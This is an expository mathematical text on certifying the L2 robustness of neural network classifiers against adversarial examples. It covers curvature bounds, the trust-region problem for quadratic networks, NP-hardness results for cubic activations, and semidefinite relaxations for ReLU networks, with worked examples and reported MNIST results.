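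Large jumps can also fail on a problem that is otherwise easy. The function x1 + 0.1x2 − x2² is concave, so it has no misleading local maxima on a ball of any size. At ε = 1, however, the iteration from 0 overshoots further at every step until it alternates between two points near (0.5, 0.9) and (0.5, −0.9). There g is about −0.2 and −0.3, although the maximum is about 1. Projected gradient with small steps avoids this. Balashov, Polyak and Tremba proved in *Gradient projection and conditional gradient methods for constrained nonconvex minimization* (2019) that with short enough steps it always approaches the set of stationary points, where moving slightly in any permitted direction changes g only to second order. For a nonconvex function, such a point might not be the global maximum.

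### Checking a maximum afterwards

Balashov and colleagues also give a test that can settle this. Suppose that a search at any radius, including one above ν/(2L), ends at a boundary point x\* where the gradient points straight outwards. If

‖∇g(x\*)‖ ≥ εL,

then x\* is a global maximum over the ball.

To prove this, let η = ‖∇g(x\*)‖/ε and h(x) = g(x) − (η/2)‖x − x0‖². Subtracting the quadratic term lowers the curvature by η, and η ≥ L, so h is concave. The gradient of h is zero at x\*, so x\* is its global maximum. Any other x in the ball has ‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε, so g(x) ≤ g(x\*).

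When ε is below ν/(2L), the test always succeeds, because the gradient at x\* has length at least ν − εL, which is more than εL. At larger radii, the outcome depends on the network. For x1 + x2², the gradient at (ε, 0) has length 1 and εL is 2ε, so the test confirms that this point is the maximum up to ε = 0.5, beyond which it no longer is. At ε = 1, the test fails at (1, 0) and succeeds at both true maxima, where the gradient has length 2. In the tanh example, the test extends the range of radii from 0.726 to about 0.91.

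Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, reach the same condition from the opposite side. They do not start from a candidate point. For a fixed η of at least L, they maximise

g(x) − (η/2)(‖x − x0‖² − ε²)

over all x, which is a concave problem. Inside the ball, the subtracted term is zero or negative, so the result is an upper bound on g there, and hence a certificate. They then choose η to make this bound as low as possible. If the maximising point lies exactly on the boundary of the ball, the subtracted term vanishes and the bound equals the true maximum. The calculation thus yields a valid certificate in every case and an exact answer in some.

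They use a similar method to find r\* directly. On the MNIST digits, it found the provably nearest adversarial example in 44% of cases for a network with one hidden layer, 23% with two and 20% with three.

### Loose curvature bounds

Everything so far depends on L, and the formula with two singular values can overestimate the curvature badly. It even depends on how one writes the function. The term x1 in the two-maxima example also equals

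(x1 + 1/4)² − (x1 − 1/4)².

With these neurons the network computes the same function, but the formula gives L = 4 instead of 2, and the threshold falls from 0.25 to 0.125. Neurons with larger input weights that cancel each other can make the threshold arbitrarily small.

Another example is g(x) = 0.01·tanh(10x1) + tanh(x2). One factor of the formula comes from the first neuron's large input weight and the other from the second neuron's large output weight, which gives L = 7.7. But neither neuron has both a large input weight and a large output weight, and the true curvature never exceeds 0.77.

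Singla and Feizi avoid this by bounding the matrix of second derivatives as a whole. For one hidden layer, this matrix is

Σ c_i h″(w_i·x + b_i) w_i w_iᵀ,

and only the factors h″ depend on x. Replacing each c_i h″ by its largest possible value gives a fixed matrix whose largest eigenvalue bounds the upward curvature everywhere, and the smallest values bound the downward curvature in the same way. For tanh, the resulting bound is never larger than the product formula. In the example with weights of 10 and 0.01, it raises the threshold from 0.065 to 0.65. For squared neurons it is exact, because h″ is constant.

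A verifier can also restrict the bound to the ball, since the proofs only compare gradients at points inside it. This matters for saturated neurons, which operate on the flat part of the tanh curve. A tanh neuron with a weight vector of length 1 and an input of 3 has a slope of 0.0099. With the global value γ = 0.77, a network of this one neuron has a threshold of 0.0064. Because the curve is nearly straight around 3, using the largest second derivative within the ball instead raises the threshold to 0.177.

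A third improvement uses a smaller constant L0 in the lower bound on the gradient's length. That bound compares each point only with x0, so L0 only has to satisfy ‖∇g(x) − ∇g(x0)‖ ≤ L0‖x − x0‖. The iteration then converges whenever ε is below ν/(L + L0). In the tanh example, L0 is about 1.17, and the threshold rises from 0.726 to 0.827. *Extending the Convexity of Nonlinear Image of a Ball Appearing in Optimization* (Argyros, 2020) used a constant of this kind to enlarge the balls covered by Polyak's convexity theorem.

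### Where the gradient vanishes

If the gradient at x0 is zero, then ν/(2L) is zero and the theorem covers no positive radius. The gradient is zero in the tanh version of the maximum cut network. At x0, every neuron that stands for a vertex receives the input 0, so these neurons all have the same slope, and the gradient is proportional to the sum of their weight vectors, which is zero in a graph network. The theorem is therefore compatible with the NP-hardness of verifying tanh networks.

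A network can be easy to verify even if its gradient at x0 is zero. For example, the function x1² − 1 has zero gradient at x0 = 0, but its maximum over the ball is clearly ε² − 1. The concave example shows that the problem can also be easy when ε is above the threshold, so the condition on ε is sufficient but not necessary.

Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are strong and do not immediately apply to most practical situations. Their experiments evaluate a different method, a relaxation for networks of any depth, and use L∞ perturbations on images, so they do not test the theorem. The paper therefore leaves open how often ν/(2L) exceeds a useful radius on trained networks. Training affects the answer. Singla and Feizi report that ordinary networks, especially deep ones, can have very large curvature bounds, and that penalising the bound during training reduces it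 with little or no loss of accuracy.

### Deeper networks and ReLU

The contraction argument uses only ν and L, not the number of layers, so the only new task for a deeper smooth network is to bound L. Singla and Feizi write the second derivatives of a deep network as a sum with one term per hidden layer, and use this formula to bound the curvature. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) bounds the Lipschitz constant of the derivative for general sequential networks. It also introduces an "anchored" Lipschitz constant, a weaker notion of smoothness that makes the resulting certificates less conservative.

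ReLU networks have no finite L, because their gradient jumps at every neuron boundary. A version of the test for a candidate maximum nevertheless works for them. If neuron i receives the input t_i at the candidate point x\*, and t_i is not 0, then for every other input t the neuron's output is at most its linear approximation at t_i plus

(t − t_i)²/(4|t_i|).

So measured from x\*, the neuron's effective curvature is at most 1/(2|t_i|), which is small if x\* is far from the neuron's boundary. Only neurons with positive output weights matter, since the others can only lower g relative to its linear approximation.

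Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification with Exactness Characterization*, prove a condition of this form for ReLU networks over the L∞ box. A local maximum is global if the gradient there is large and the neuron inputs are far from zero, relative to the size of the box and the positive output weights. They expect networks trained on adversarial examples to meet this condition more often, because such training tends to make a network nearly linear around its inputs.

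The same inequality gives a test for the global maximum over the L2 ball. Let Λ be the largest eigenvalue of the sum of c_i/(2|t_i|)·w_i w_iᵀ over all neurons with positive c_i. If the gradient at x\* points straight outwards and its length is at least εΛ, then x\* is the global maximum.

In the two-neuron ReLU network from the previous section, max(0, x1 + 0.2) + 4·max(0, x2 − 0.6) − 1, the candidate is (ε, 0) and the gradient there has length 1. The second neuron receives the input −0.6, so its term in Λ is 4/1.2, or about 3.33. For radii near 0.3, this is larger than the first neuron's term. The test therefore confirms the maximum up to ε = 0.3, which is beyond the nearest neuron boundary at 0.2 but well short of r\* ≈ 0.776.

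## Quadratic networks and the trust-region problem

For smooth networks in general, the condition ε < ν/(2L) limits exact verification to small balls. But if every neuron squares its input, a verifier can compute the maximum of g over an L2 ball of any radius in polynomial time, even if g is not concave.

With h(t) = t², the attack objective is a quadratic function. Writing x = x0 + z gives

g(x0 + z) = g(x0) + q·z + ½ zᵀHz,

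where q = 2Σ c_i (w_i·x0 + b_i) w_i is the gradient at x0. The matrix of second derivatives, H = 2Σ c_i w_i w_iᵀ, is the same at every input. Maximising this function over all z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε is the trust-region problem. The name comes from general optimisation methods that repeatedly replace a complicated function with a quadratic approximation and trust it only within a ball around the current point.

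Neurons with squared activations can produce every quadratic function. Biases supply the linear terms, and a product of two inputs requires two neurons, since 4x1x2 = (x1 + x2)² − (x1 − x2)².

### Recognising a global maximum

A point z of the ball is a global maximum exactly when some number λ meets three conditions:

- (λI − H)z = q.
- λ is at least 0 and at least the largest eigenvalue of H.
- Either ‖z‖ = ε or λ = 0.

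The first condition means that the gradient at z, q + Hz, equals λz. On the boundary of the ball, the gradient therefore points straight outwards or vanishes.

These conditions are sufficient because subtracting a quadratic term with curvature λ makes g concave, as in the previous section's test for a candidate maximum. That test could fail at a true maximum because it used L, which bounds the curvature in both directions. For a quadratic function, the test never fails at a true maximum if L is replaced with the largest eigenvalue of H.

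To see that the eigenvalue condition is also necessary, suppose that z lies on the boundary and meets the first condition with a λ below the largest eigenvalue. For any other boundary point z′,

g(x0 + z′) − g(x0 + z) = ½ (z′ − z)ᵀ(H − λI)(z′ − z).

Some direction v makes vᵀ(H − λI)v positive. The line through z in this direction meets the sphere at a second point, unless it is tangent to the sphere, in which case tilting v slightly gives a line that does. Since g is higher at the second point than at z, z is not the global maximum.

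### The search for λ

In coordinates along the eigenvectors of H, with eigenvalues μ_i, the first condition becomes z_i = q_i/(λ − μ_i). The remaining task is to choose λ so that z has length ε:

Σ q_i²/(λ − μ_i)² = ε².

When λ is above the largest eigenvalue, the left side falls steadily as λ grows, so bisection finds the solution. The problem has n unknown coordinates, but the search is over a single number. (If all eigenvalues are negative, g has a single peak, and the verifier first checks whether this lies inside the ball. In that case λ = 0.)

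As an example, let x0 = 0, ε = 1 and g(x) = x1 + 0.1x2 + x2². Then q = (1, 0.1), the eigenvalues are 0 and 2, and the equation is

1/λ² + 0.01/(λ − 2)² = 1.

At λ = 2.1 the left side is 1.23, and at λ = 2.2 it is 0.46, so the solution lies between them, at λ ≈ 2.114. This gives z = (0.473, 0.881) and a maximum of 1.337. The function has another peak on the circle at (0.531, −0.847), where g is 1.164. That point also satisfies the equation, but with λ ≈ 1.88, which is below the largest eigenvalue. A quadratic function on a ball can have at most one local maximum that is not global, as Song, Xia and Zheng (2022) recall in *On globally solving nonconvex trust region subproblem via projected gradient method*.

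The correct λ is a root of a polynomial of degree at most 2n whose coefficients have moderate length, so polynomially many digits are enough to decide whether the maximum is below 0, even when the maximum is exactly 0.

### The hard case

Without the term 0.1x2, this is the function x1 + x2² from the previous section, where the iteration missed the maximum. Now q = (1, 0) has no component along (0, 1), the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. For λ above 2, the length of z is 1/λ, which is less than 0.5, so no such λ gives a point at distance 1, a situation specialists call the hard case.

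The solution is to set λ equal to the largest eigenvalue. With λ = 2, the first condition requires 2z1 = 1 and leaves z2 free. Choosing z2 so that z has length 1 gives

z = (0.5, ±0.866), with g = 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25.

Both points are global maxima. For general ε, the maximum is ε when ε ≤ 0.5 and ε² + 0.25 when ε > 0.5. If we subtract 1.1 from g, as before, r\* is √0.85, or about 0.92.

A certificate does not need the exact λ. By the argument behind Singla and Feizi's upper bound, any λ above 0 and above the largest eigenvalue gives

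max g ≤ g(x0) + ½ qᵀ(λI − H)⁻¹q + ½ λε².

Setting λ = 2.01 gives an upper bound of 1.254 for x1 + x2² at ε = 1. So a verifier can bound the maximum accurately in the hard case, even though the maximum is difficult to locate.

A verifier can compute r\* directly, instead of searching over ε, by minimising ‖z‖² subject to g(x0 + z) ≥ 0. This is a generalised trust-region problem, in which the constraint can be any quadratic inequality. *A linear-time algorithm for generalized trust region subproblems* (2018) gives an approximate method that, under a regularity condition, runs in time proportional to the number of nonzero entries in the input.

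### Why the semidefinite relaxation is exact

Another way to solve the problem is to replace the products z_i z_j with the entries of a matrix Z. The relaxed problem is to maximise

g(x0) + q·z + ½ tr(HZ)

subject to tr(Z) ≤ ε² and the condition that Z − zzᵀ has no negative eigenvalues. If Z = zzᵀ, this is the original problem.

Suppose the best Z exceeds zzᵀ. The surplus Z − zzᵀ contributes the most when it lies entirely along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, so we can write it as yyᵀ for a multiple y of that eigenvector, with ‖y‖² = ε² − ‖z‖². The line through z in the direction of y meets the sphere at two points. The point z is a weighted average of these two points, and averaging g over them with the same weights gives the relaxed value, so at least one of the two points is as good as the relaxed solution.

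In the example, the relaxed solution is z = (0.5, 0) with y = (0, 0.866). The two points are the two maxima, each with weight one half.

The ball imposes only one constraint, but the same kind of relaxation for maximum cut has one for every vertex. Moving along one line cannot restore all of these constraints, which is why the relaxation overestimates maximum cuts.

### Solvers and their costs

The classical solvers find λ by solving a sequence of linear systems with the matrix λI − H. *On solving trust-region and other regularised subproblems in optimization* (Gould, Robinson and Thorne, 2010) reduces the number of systems by using high-order polynomial approximations. Factorising a general n by n matrix takes about n³ steps, which is manageable for an image of 784 pixels. For a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, H would have about 72 billion entries.

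Large problems need methods that only multiply H by vectors. For a quadratic network,

Hv = 2Σ c_i (w_i·v) w_i,

so each product takes two passes through the hidden weights and there is no need to store H.

*A Linear-Time Algorithm for Trust Region Problems* (Hazan and Koren, 2014) gave the first method proven to run in time linear in the size of the input. For a matrix with N nonzero entries and an accuracy of δ, it takes about N/√δ steps, up to logarithmic factors. Finding the largest eigenvalue alone takes about as long, so the linear term and the constraint add almost nothing to the running time.

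The method guesses a value for the maximum and tests whether any point of the ball reaches it. It relaxes this test to a semidefinite program with two constraints, one for the value and one for the ball. The dual has one unknown, the relative weight of the two constraints, which the method finds by binary search with one approximate eigenvalue computation per step. A small slack in the constraints avoids the hard case. The eigenvalue computations use random starting vectors, so the answer is correct only with high probability, but the bound for a fixed λ can be used to check it independently.

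In *First-Order Methods for Nonconvex Quadratic Minimization*, Carmon and Duchi (2020) analysed a more common approach, which maximises g over combinations of q, Hq, H²q and so on. With t such vectors, the error falls at least as fast as 1/t² (apart from a logarithmic factor), and exponentially in t if λ is well above the largest eigenvalue. The basic method fails in the hard case. For x1 + x2², Hq is zero, so the search never leaves the x1 axis and returns 1 instead of 1.25. Adding one random direction, or slightly perturbing q at random, restores the guarantee with high probability.

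Even projected gradient usually finds the global maximum. Carmon and Duchi proved that it does if it starts at x0, its step size is at most 1/‖H‖, and q has a nonzero component along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. With such short steps, each coordinate of z (along the eigenvectors) keeps the sign of the matching coordinate of q. Where the search ends, the first coordinate satisfies (λ − μ_1)z_1 = q_1, where μ_1 is the largest eigenvalue. Since z_1 and q_1 have the same sign, λ must exceed μ_1, so the point is the global maximum. In the example with the extra term 0.1x2, the search stays where x2 is positive, so it cannot end at the false peak. The result gives no explicit rate of convergence for the ball.

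To cover the hard case too, Beck and Vaisbourd run the search twice, once from the centre of the ball and once from a random point. They prove in *Globally Solving the Trust Region Subproblem Using Simple First-Order Methods* that the better of the two results is a global maximum with probability 1.

Song and colleagues point out two weaknesses of this approach. The random run can converge very slowly to a saddle point, as it does from a sizeable share of starting points in one of their two-dimensional examples. The false peak can also be almost as high as the true one, so choosing between the two results may require very precise arithmetic. This second weakness matters less for verification, which needs only the maximum value and not its location.

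Their own method needs only one run. It adds a second vector y of n variables and maximises

q·z + ½ zᵀHz + ½ yᵀHy over ‖z‖² + ‖y‖² ≤ ε².

This is the semidefinite relaxation with the surplus written as yyᵀ. Every local maximum is global, and projected gradient ascent from a random starting point reaches a global maximum with probability 1. If the final y is nonzero, moving from z along y to the sphere gives a solution of the original problem.

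### Approximating a smooth network

A verifier can also use the trust-region problem for networks that are not quadratic. Dvijotham and colleagues replace g by its second-order expansion around x0, which gives a trust-region problem where q is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives at x0. They prove that the maxima of g and its expansion over the ball differ by at most κε³. Unlike the convergence theorem for the iteration, this result holds for every radius and needs no condition on the gradient.

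To derive κ, let η be the largest absolute value of the third derivative of h. When the input moves by z, the input to neuron i changes by w_i·z, and Taylor's theorem bounds the error of the quadratic approximation to h by (η/6)|w_i·z|³. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w_i·z| is at most ‖w_i‖ε. Adding the errors of all neurons gives

κ = (η/6) Σ |c_i| ‖w_i‖³.

The paper omits the absolute values from this sum, which cannot be right. For tanh(x1) − tanh(x2), the printed formula gives κ = 0, although the function is not quadratic.

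The semidefinite program in the paper also contains a misprint. It requires tr(Z) ≤ ε, but Z stands for zzᵀ, whose trace is ‖z‖², so the bound should be ε². The printed version solves the problem for a ball of radius √ε. If ε is below 1, this ball is too large, so the certificate is valid but weak. If ε is above 1, the ball is too small, so the certificate can be wrong.

For the tanh network 2·tanh(x1) + tanh(x2) − 1.1 at x0 = 0, η is 2 and κ is (2/6)(2 + 1) = 1. The second derivative of tanh is zero at 0, so H = 0 and the expansion is linear. At ε = 0.5 the expansion's maximum is 0.5·√5 − 1.1, or about 0.018. The network's true maximum therefore lies between 0.018 − 0.125 = −0.107 and 0.018 + 0.125 = 0.143. These bounds don't establish whether the network is robust at this radius, although the iteration showed that it is, with a maximum of about −0.04.

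Over all radii, the theorem does somewhat better here than the first-order bounds from the previous section:

| Method | Proves robustness up to | Proves an adversarial example exists from |
|---|---|---|
| Linear approximation with error Lε²/2 | 0.429 | 0.627 |
| Quadratic approximation with error κε³ | 0.451 | 0.579 |
| Exact value of r\* | 0.521 | 0.521 |

The constant κ can be far too large for wide networks, because it treats z as if it could point in the direction of every w_i at once. For 100 tanh neurons with output weights of 1 and perpendicular weight vectors of length 1, κ is about 33. A small change to the proof avoids most of this. Since |w_i·z|³ is at most ε‖w_i‖(w_i·z)², the total error is at most

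(ηε/6) Σ |c_i| ‖w_i‖ (w_i·z)².

For the 100 neurons, this never exceeds ε³/3, which is 100 times smaller than κε³. The new error term is quadratic in z, so a verifier can add it to the expansion and solve a single trust-region problem to get the upper bound. In the two-neuron example, this raises the certified radius from 0.451 to about 0.465.

Either way, the error grows with the cube of the weights. Doubling every w_i multiplies κ by eight, so the theorem helps little with steep neurons such as those in the tanh version of the maximum cut network.

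### Cubed activations

Moving from squared to cubed activations makes verification NP-hard. Nesterov proved in 2003 that maximising a cubic form, a polynomial in which every term has degree three, over a sphere is NP-hard, and Hillar and Lim later included this among many hardness results for tensors. A one-hidden-layer network with cubed activations can compute every cubic form, because four neurons are enough for a product of three inputs:

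24abc = (a + b + c)³ − (a + b − c)³ − (a − b + c)³ − (−a + b + c)³.

The proof uses cliques. For a graph, the network has one input x_v for each vertex v and one input y_e for each edge e. It computes F, the sum of x_u x_v y_e over all edges e with endpoints u and v.

Suppose that the vertex inputs have total squared length a, and the edge inputs 1 − a. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best choice of edge inputs gives

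F = √(1 − a) · √(Σ x_u² x_v²),

where the sum runs over all edges. The numbers x_v²/a are nonnegative and add up to 1. Motzkin and Straus proved in 1965 that for such numbers the sum of the products over all edges is at most ½(1 − 1/ω), where ω is the size of the largest clique. Equal shares for the vertices of a largest clique reach this bound. The best value of a is 2/3, so the maximum of F over the unit ball is

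M = √(2(1 − 1/ω)/27).

If g = F − T and x0 = 0, then r\* is the cube root of T/M, because scaling the input by r multiplies F by r³. An exact verifier could therefore find M and, from it, the size ω of the largest clique, which is NP-hard to compute. For a triangle, ω = 3 and M = 2/9, so r\* = 0.5 when T = 1/36. A graph with edges but no triangle has ω = 2 and M ≈ 0.192.

Adding a second hidden layer of squared neurons has the same effect. The first layer computes the squares x_v², and the second computes products of these squares from their sums and differences. The network can then output the sum of x_u² x_v² over all edges, whose maximum over the unit ball is ½(1 − 1/ω).

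### The Euclidean distance degree

*Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) measures the difficulty of verification by counting critical points, which are the points of the decision boundary g = 0 where the line to x0 is perpendicular to the boundary. The nearest adversarial example is one of them. The count includes points with complex coordinates so that it is the same for almost every x0. Geometers call this count the Euclidean distance degree of the boundary.

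The distance from x0 = 0 to points on the parabola x1 + x2² = 1.1 has three critical points. Two are the nearest adversarial examples, (0.5, ±0.775), at distance 0.92. The third is (1.1, 0), where the misleading iteration from the previous section would have placed the boundary.

For a one-hidden-layer network with n inputs, let m be the smaller of n and the number of neurons. For almost all weights, Alexandr and colleagues find

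- 2m critical points with squared activations,
- 3(2^m − 1) critical points with cubed activations.

For 784 inputs and at least as many neurons, these counts are 1,568 and about 3 × 10^236.

The quadratic count is easy to check when m = n. At a critical point, z = τ(q + Hz) for some number τ. In coordinates along the eigenvectors of H, this gives z_i = τq_i/(1 − τμ_i). Substituting this into g = 0 and clearing the denominators gives an equation of degree 2n in τ. Special boundaries have fewer critical points. For example, a circle has only two, the nearest point and the farthest, while an ellipse has four.

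A simple network confirms the cubic count. Take n neurons with cubic activation, each with a different single input, so that g(x) = Σ c_i x_i³ − T, with all c_i nonzero, T > 0 and x0 = 0. At a critical point, x_i = 3τc_i x_i², so each x_i is either 0 or 1/(3τc_i). There are 2^n − 1 ways to choose which inputs are nonzero. For each choice, the condition g = 0 fixes τ³ and so allows three complex values of τ, which gives 3(2^n − 1) critical points in total.

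This example also shows that having many critical points does not make verification hard. Exactly one of the three values of τ is real, so there are 2^n − 1 real critical points. But the nearest one always has a single nonzero input, the one with the largest |c_i|, and r\* is the cube root of T/|c_i|. The Euclidean distance degree determines the work needed by an algorithm that lists every critical point, but other algorithms may avoid listing them, as trust-region solvers do.

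Alexandr and colleagues list all the critical points using homotopy continuation, which starts with a system of polynomial equations whose solutions are known, gradually changes it into the system for these points, and follows each solution as it moves. The nearest real solution gives r\*.

The experiments used small networks with eight-dimensional inputs and two classes. For half of the 160 test inputs, the networks had been trained to have an adversarial example just inside the edge of the ball. The method never declared any of these 80 inputs robust. It found adversarial examples for 20% to 60% of the other 80, depending on the network and radius.

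| Activation | Hidden neurons | Critical points | Average time per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 6 | 12 | about 0.05 s |
| Squared | 10 | 16 | about 0.03 s |
| Cubed | 6 | 189 | 5.4 to 5.8 s |
| Cubed | 10 | 765 | 4.5 to 4.6 s |

Going from squares to cubes made verification about a hundred times slower. But the cubed networks with 765 critical points took slightly less time than those with 189, possibly because the method followed as many paths for the narrower networks as for the wider ones, with the surplus paths running off to infinity. Alexandr and colleagues describe this problem in a separate experiment.

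That experiment used a simplified form of self-attention, the mechanism language models use to relate the words of a text to each other. This form omits the usual normalisation step, so its output is a cubic polynomial. With eight input numbers, the decision boundaries had between 7 and 479 critical points, depending on the architecture, compared with 765 for a general cubic. For some architectures, the number of critical points was small and did not change with the number of inputs.

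Only real critical points can be adversarial examples, and these are usually much rarer than complex ones. For random networks with one very wide hidden layer and activation t^d, the average number of real critical points grows at most like d^(n/2) for a fixed number of inputs n, while the complex count grows like d^n. The bound on the real count includes an unspecified factor that depends on n, so it does not show how that count grows with n. With one input and cubed activations, an average of about 1.34 of the 3 complex critical points are real.

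### Pixel limits

Every pixel in a valid image must also lie between 0 (black) and 1 (white), so an attacker can use only the part of the L2 ball inside this box. A certificate for the whole ball remains valid, because the limits only remove inputs. If the trust-region solution satisfies the limits, it is still the exact maximum. Otherwise, a verifier that ignores the limits may report an adversarial example that is not a valid image.

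The trust-region problem can still be solved efficiently with one extra linear constraint, and *A Second-Order Cone Based Approach for Solving the Trust Region Subproblem* (2016) cites several algorithms for that case. But an image has two such constraints per pixel, its minimum and maximum values, and many of them can restrict the perturbation even in a tiny ball. For example, most pixels of an MNIST digit are exactly black, so an attacker can only brighten them.

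With these limits, verifying a quadratic network is NP-hard at every radius. Let x0 be an entirely black image with one pixel per vertex of a graph, and let

F(z) = 2Σ z_u z_v − θ(Σ z_v)²,

where the first sum runs over the edges and the second over the vertices. If all z_v are nonnegative and add up to s, the theorem of Motzkin and Straus shows that F is at most s²(1 − 1/ω − θ), and equal brightening of a largest clique reaches this value. Choose θ strictly between 1 − 1/k and 1 − 1/(k + 1). If the graph has no clique of k + 1 vertices, F is never positive. If it has one, F is positive for some images in every ball around x0. A suitable small threshold T for g = F − T therefore makes the network robust exactly when there is no such clique. If pixels could also become negative, a single eigenvalue computation would answer the robustness question for this network.

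*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) gives an approximate method for quadratic classifiers when the only constraint is an L∞ box. The method solves a semidefinite relaxation with one vector per input coordinate, then uses random projections to turn the vectors into numbers. With high probability, it either proves that there is no adversarial example within radius ε or finds one within radius C√(log n)·ε, where n is the number of input coordinates and C is a constant. For 784 pixels, √(log n) is about 2.6.

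## Certificates for trained image classifiers

Exact methods rarely finish on trained image classifiers at useful radii, so researchers use certificates instead. They judge certificates by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at a given radius. Certified accuracy cannot exceed the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under an attack at that radius.

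### Curvature certificates for smooth networks

For smooth networks, Singla and Feizi turn a bound on curvature into a certified radius. Let U be the largest upward curvature that g can have in any direction at any input. For a number η ≥ 0, define

D(η) = the minimum over all x of ½‖x − x0‖² − η·g(x).

If x is an adversarial example, g(x) is at least 0, so ½‖x − x0‖² is at least D(η). Every adversarial example is therefore at least √(2D(η)) away from x0.

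Computing D(η) is easy when the function to minimise is convex. The function's first term has curvature 1 in every direction, and its second term can lower this by at most ηU, so the function is convex for any η up to 1/U. The verifier searches this range for the η that maximises D(η).

At η = 0 the minimising point is x0. As η grows, the point moves towards the decision boundary, and D keeps increasing as long as g is negative at that point. If the point reaches the boundary before η reaches 1/U, it is an adversarial example at exactly the certified distance, so the certificate equals r\*. If η reaches 1/U first, the certificate is only a lower bound on r\*.

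In the tanh network 2·tanh(x1) + tanh(x2) − 1.1, the curvature bound U is 1.54 and the limit on η is 0.65. The minimising point reaches the boundary at η ≈ 0.28, below the limit, so the method finds the exact r\*, which is about 0.521. With a curvature bound ten times too large, the limit would be 0.065 and the certified radius about 0.35. Singla and Feizi define their certificate as the distance from x0 to the minimising point, which in this case is 0.14. This certificate is valid, but it is smaller than the radius that follows from D(η) whenever the search stops at the limit.

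The shares of MNIST images given earlier as having exact certificates (44%, 23% and 20% for one, two and three hidden layers) are for networks trained with a penalty on the curvature bound. With ordinary training, the shares were 2.24%, 0.12% and 0.01%. The penalty lowered test accuracy by 0.5, 0.9 and 3 percentage points. At a fixed radius of 0.5, the related bound on the maximum of g was exact for every image on the penalised networks, but for only 5% of images on the ordinary network with one hidden layer and for none on the deeper ordinary networks.

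Depth is a problem because the curvature bound multiplies the norms of successive weight matrices. The next table compares average certified radii with those of CROWN, which uses linear bounds on each neuron.

| Hidden layers | Ordinary training: curvature | Ordinary training: CROWN | Curvature penalty: curvature | Curvature penalty: CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.485 | 0.284 | 0.847 | 0.325 |
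| 2 | 0.069 | 0.246 | 1.078 | 0.398 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.195 | 1.053 | 0.406 |

Singla and Feizi also trained networks on the worst perturbations that their method found. At radius 1.58, these networks had certified accuracy of 69.8%, 57.8% and 53.2% with one, two and three hidden layers. Networks trained with earlier methods, which used looser relaxations, reached about 45% at each depth and had lower ordinary accuracy. Unless stated otherwise, all these figures cover only the wrong class with the highest score at x0. A full certificate would have to cover all nine wrong classes.

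### Why neuron-by-neuron bounds are loose on a ball

ReLU networks have no finite curvature bound, and the fastest verifiers for them use linear bounds. If a neuron's input t stays between l < 0 and u > 0, then max(0, t) lies on or below the straight line through its values at l and u. Replacing neurons by such lines, layer by layer, turns g into a linear function of the input, which is easy to maximise over the ball.

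Consider the sum of max(0, x_i) over n inputs, with x0 = 0 and ε = 1. Each input ranges from −1 to 1, so the line for each neuron is (x_i + 1)/2. Adding the lines gives the bound

½ Σ x_i + n/2,

whose maximum over the ball is (√n + n)/2. The true maximum is √n. For n = 100, the bound is 55 and the truth is 10.

Bounding each term by its own line does not account for the constraint that the inputs cannot all be large at once in the unit ball. Since max(0, t) = t/2 + |t|/2, the sum equals ½ Σ x_i + ½ Σ |x_i|, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality Σ |x_i| is at most √n on the ball. We can therefore keep the slopes and lower the constant from n/2 to √n/2. The new linear bound has maximum √n, which is also the exact maximum of the sum.

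### The semidefinite relaxation

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, introduced a systematic way to bound ReLU neurons jointly. A neuron with input t has output z = max(0, t) exactly when

z ≥ 0, z ≥ t and z(z − t) = 0.

The last condition contains products of neuron values. The relaxation collects the constant 1, all inputs and all neuron outputs in one vector v, and replaces each product v_i v_j with an entry of a matrix. All the conditions are then linear in these entries. A genuine input gives a matrix of rank one, but the relaxation requires only that the matrix have no negative eigenvalues, as in the relaxations for maximum cut and the trust-region problem.

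Semidefinite relaxation suits the L2 ball because the ball is defined by a sum of squares, which becomes a single linear condition on the relaxation's matrix. This condition still links all the inputs, whereas neuron-by-neuron bounds keep only an interval for each neuron and lose that link.

Unless P = NP, the relaxation cannot be exact for every network with one hidden layer. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, observed that it is often loose for the usual attack problem and studied a restricted one instead. The task is to find the input nearest to x0 for which the hidden layer's output is within distance ρ of a target vector ẑ. For one hidden layer with weight matrix W, Zhang proved that the relaxation is exact in either of two cases:

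- The output at x0 is already within ρ of the target, so the answer is x0.
- ρ is less than ẑ_min/(2(1 + κ)), and every neuron's input at x0 differs from its target by less than ẑ_min²/(2ρκ).

Here ẑ_min is the smallest entry of ẑ. The number κ is ‖W‖² times the largest absolute row sum of (WWᵀ)⁻¹. It equals 1 if the weight vectors are perpendicular and of equal length, and is large if they are nearly linearly dependent.

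The theorem's second case applies only when ρ is smaller than every entry of the target, so all neurons must be on at any solution. The network is linear there, so finding the nearest input is already a convex problem. The usual attack problem corresponds to letting ρ grow without limit while the target moves away, which violates the second condition.

In Zhang's experiments on the restricted problem, the relaxation was exact in all 1,000 test cases for the first layer of a convolutional network, but in none when a second layer was included. An inexact relaxation can still certify most images.

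### Results on small MNIST networks in 2023

The size of the matrix is the main obstacle in practice. For an MNIST network with a single layer of 200 neurons, it has about a million entries, close to the limit of general-purpose solvers. Chiu and Zhang (2023), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, write the matrix as the product of a tall, narrow matrix and its transpose. In their experiments, the narrow matrix needed at most ten columns.

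The smaller problem is not convex, so a solver might stop at a suboptimal point. This would weaken the bound but not invalidate it, because the solver also returns a multiplier for each constraint, and any multipliers with the right signs give a valid bound after one eigenvalue computation.

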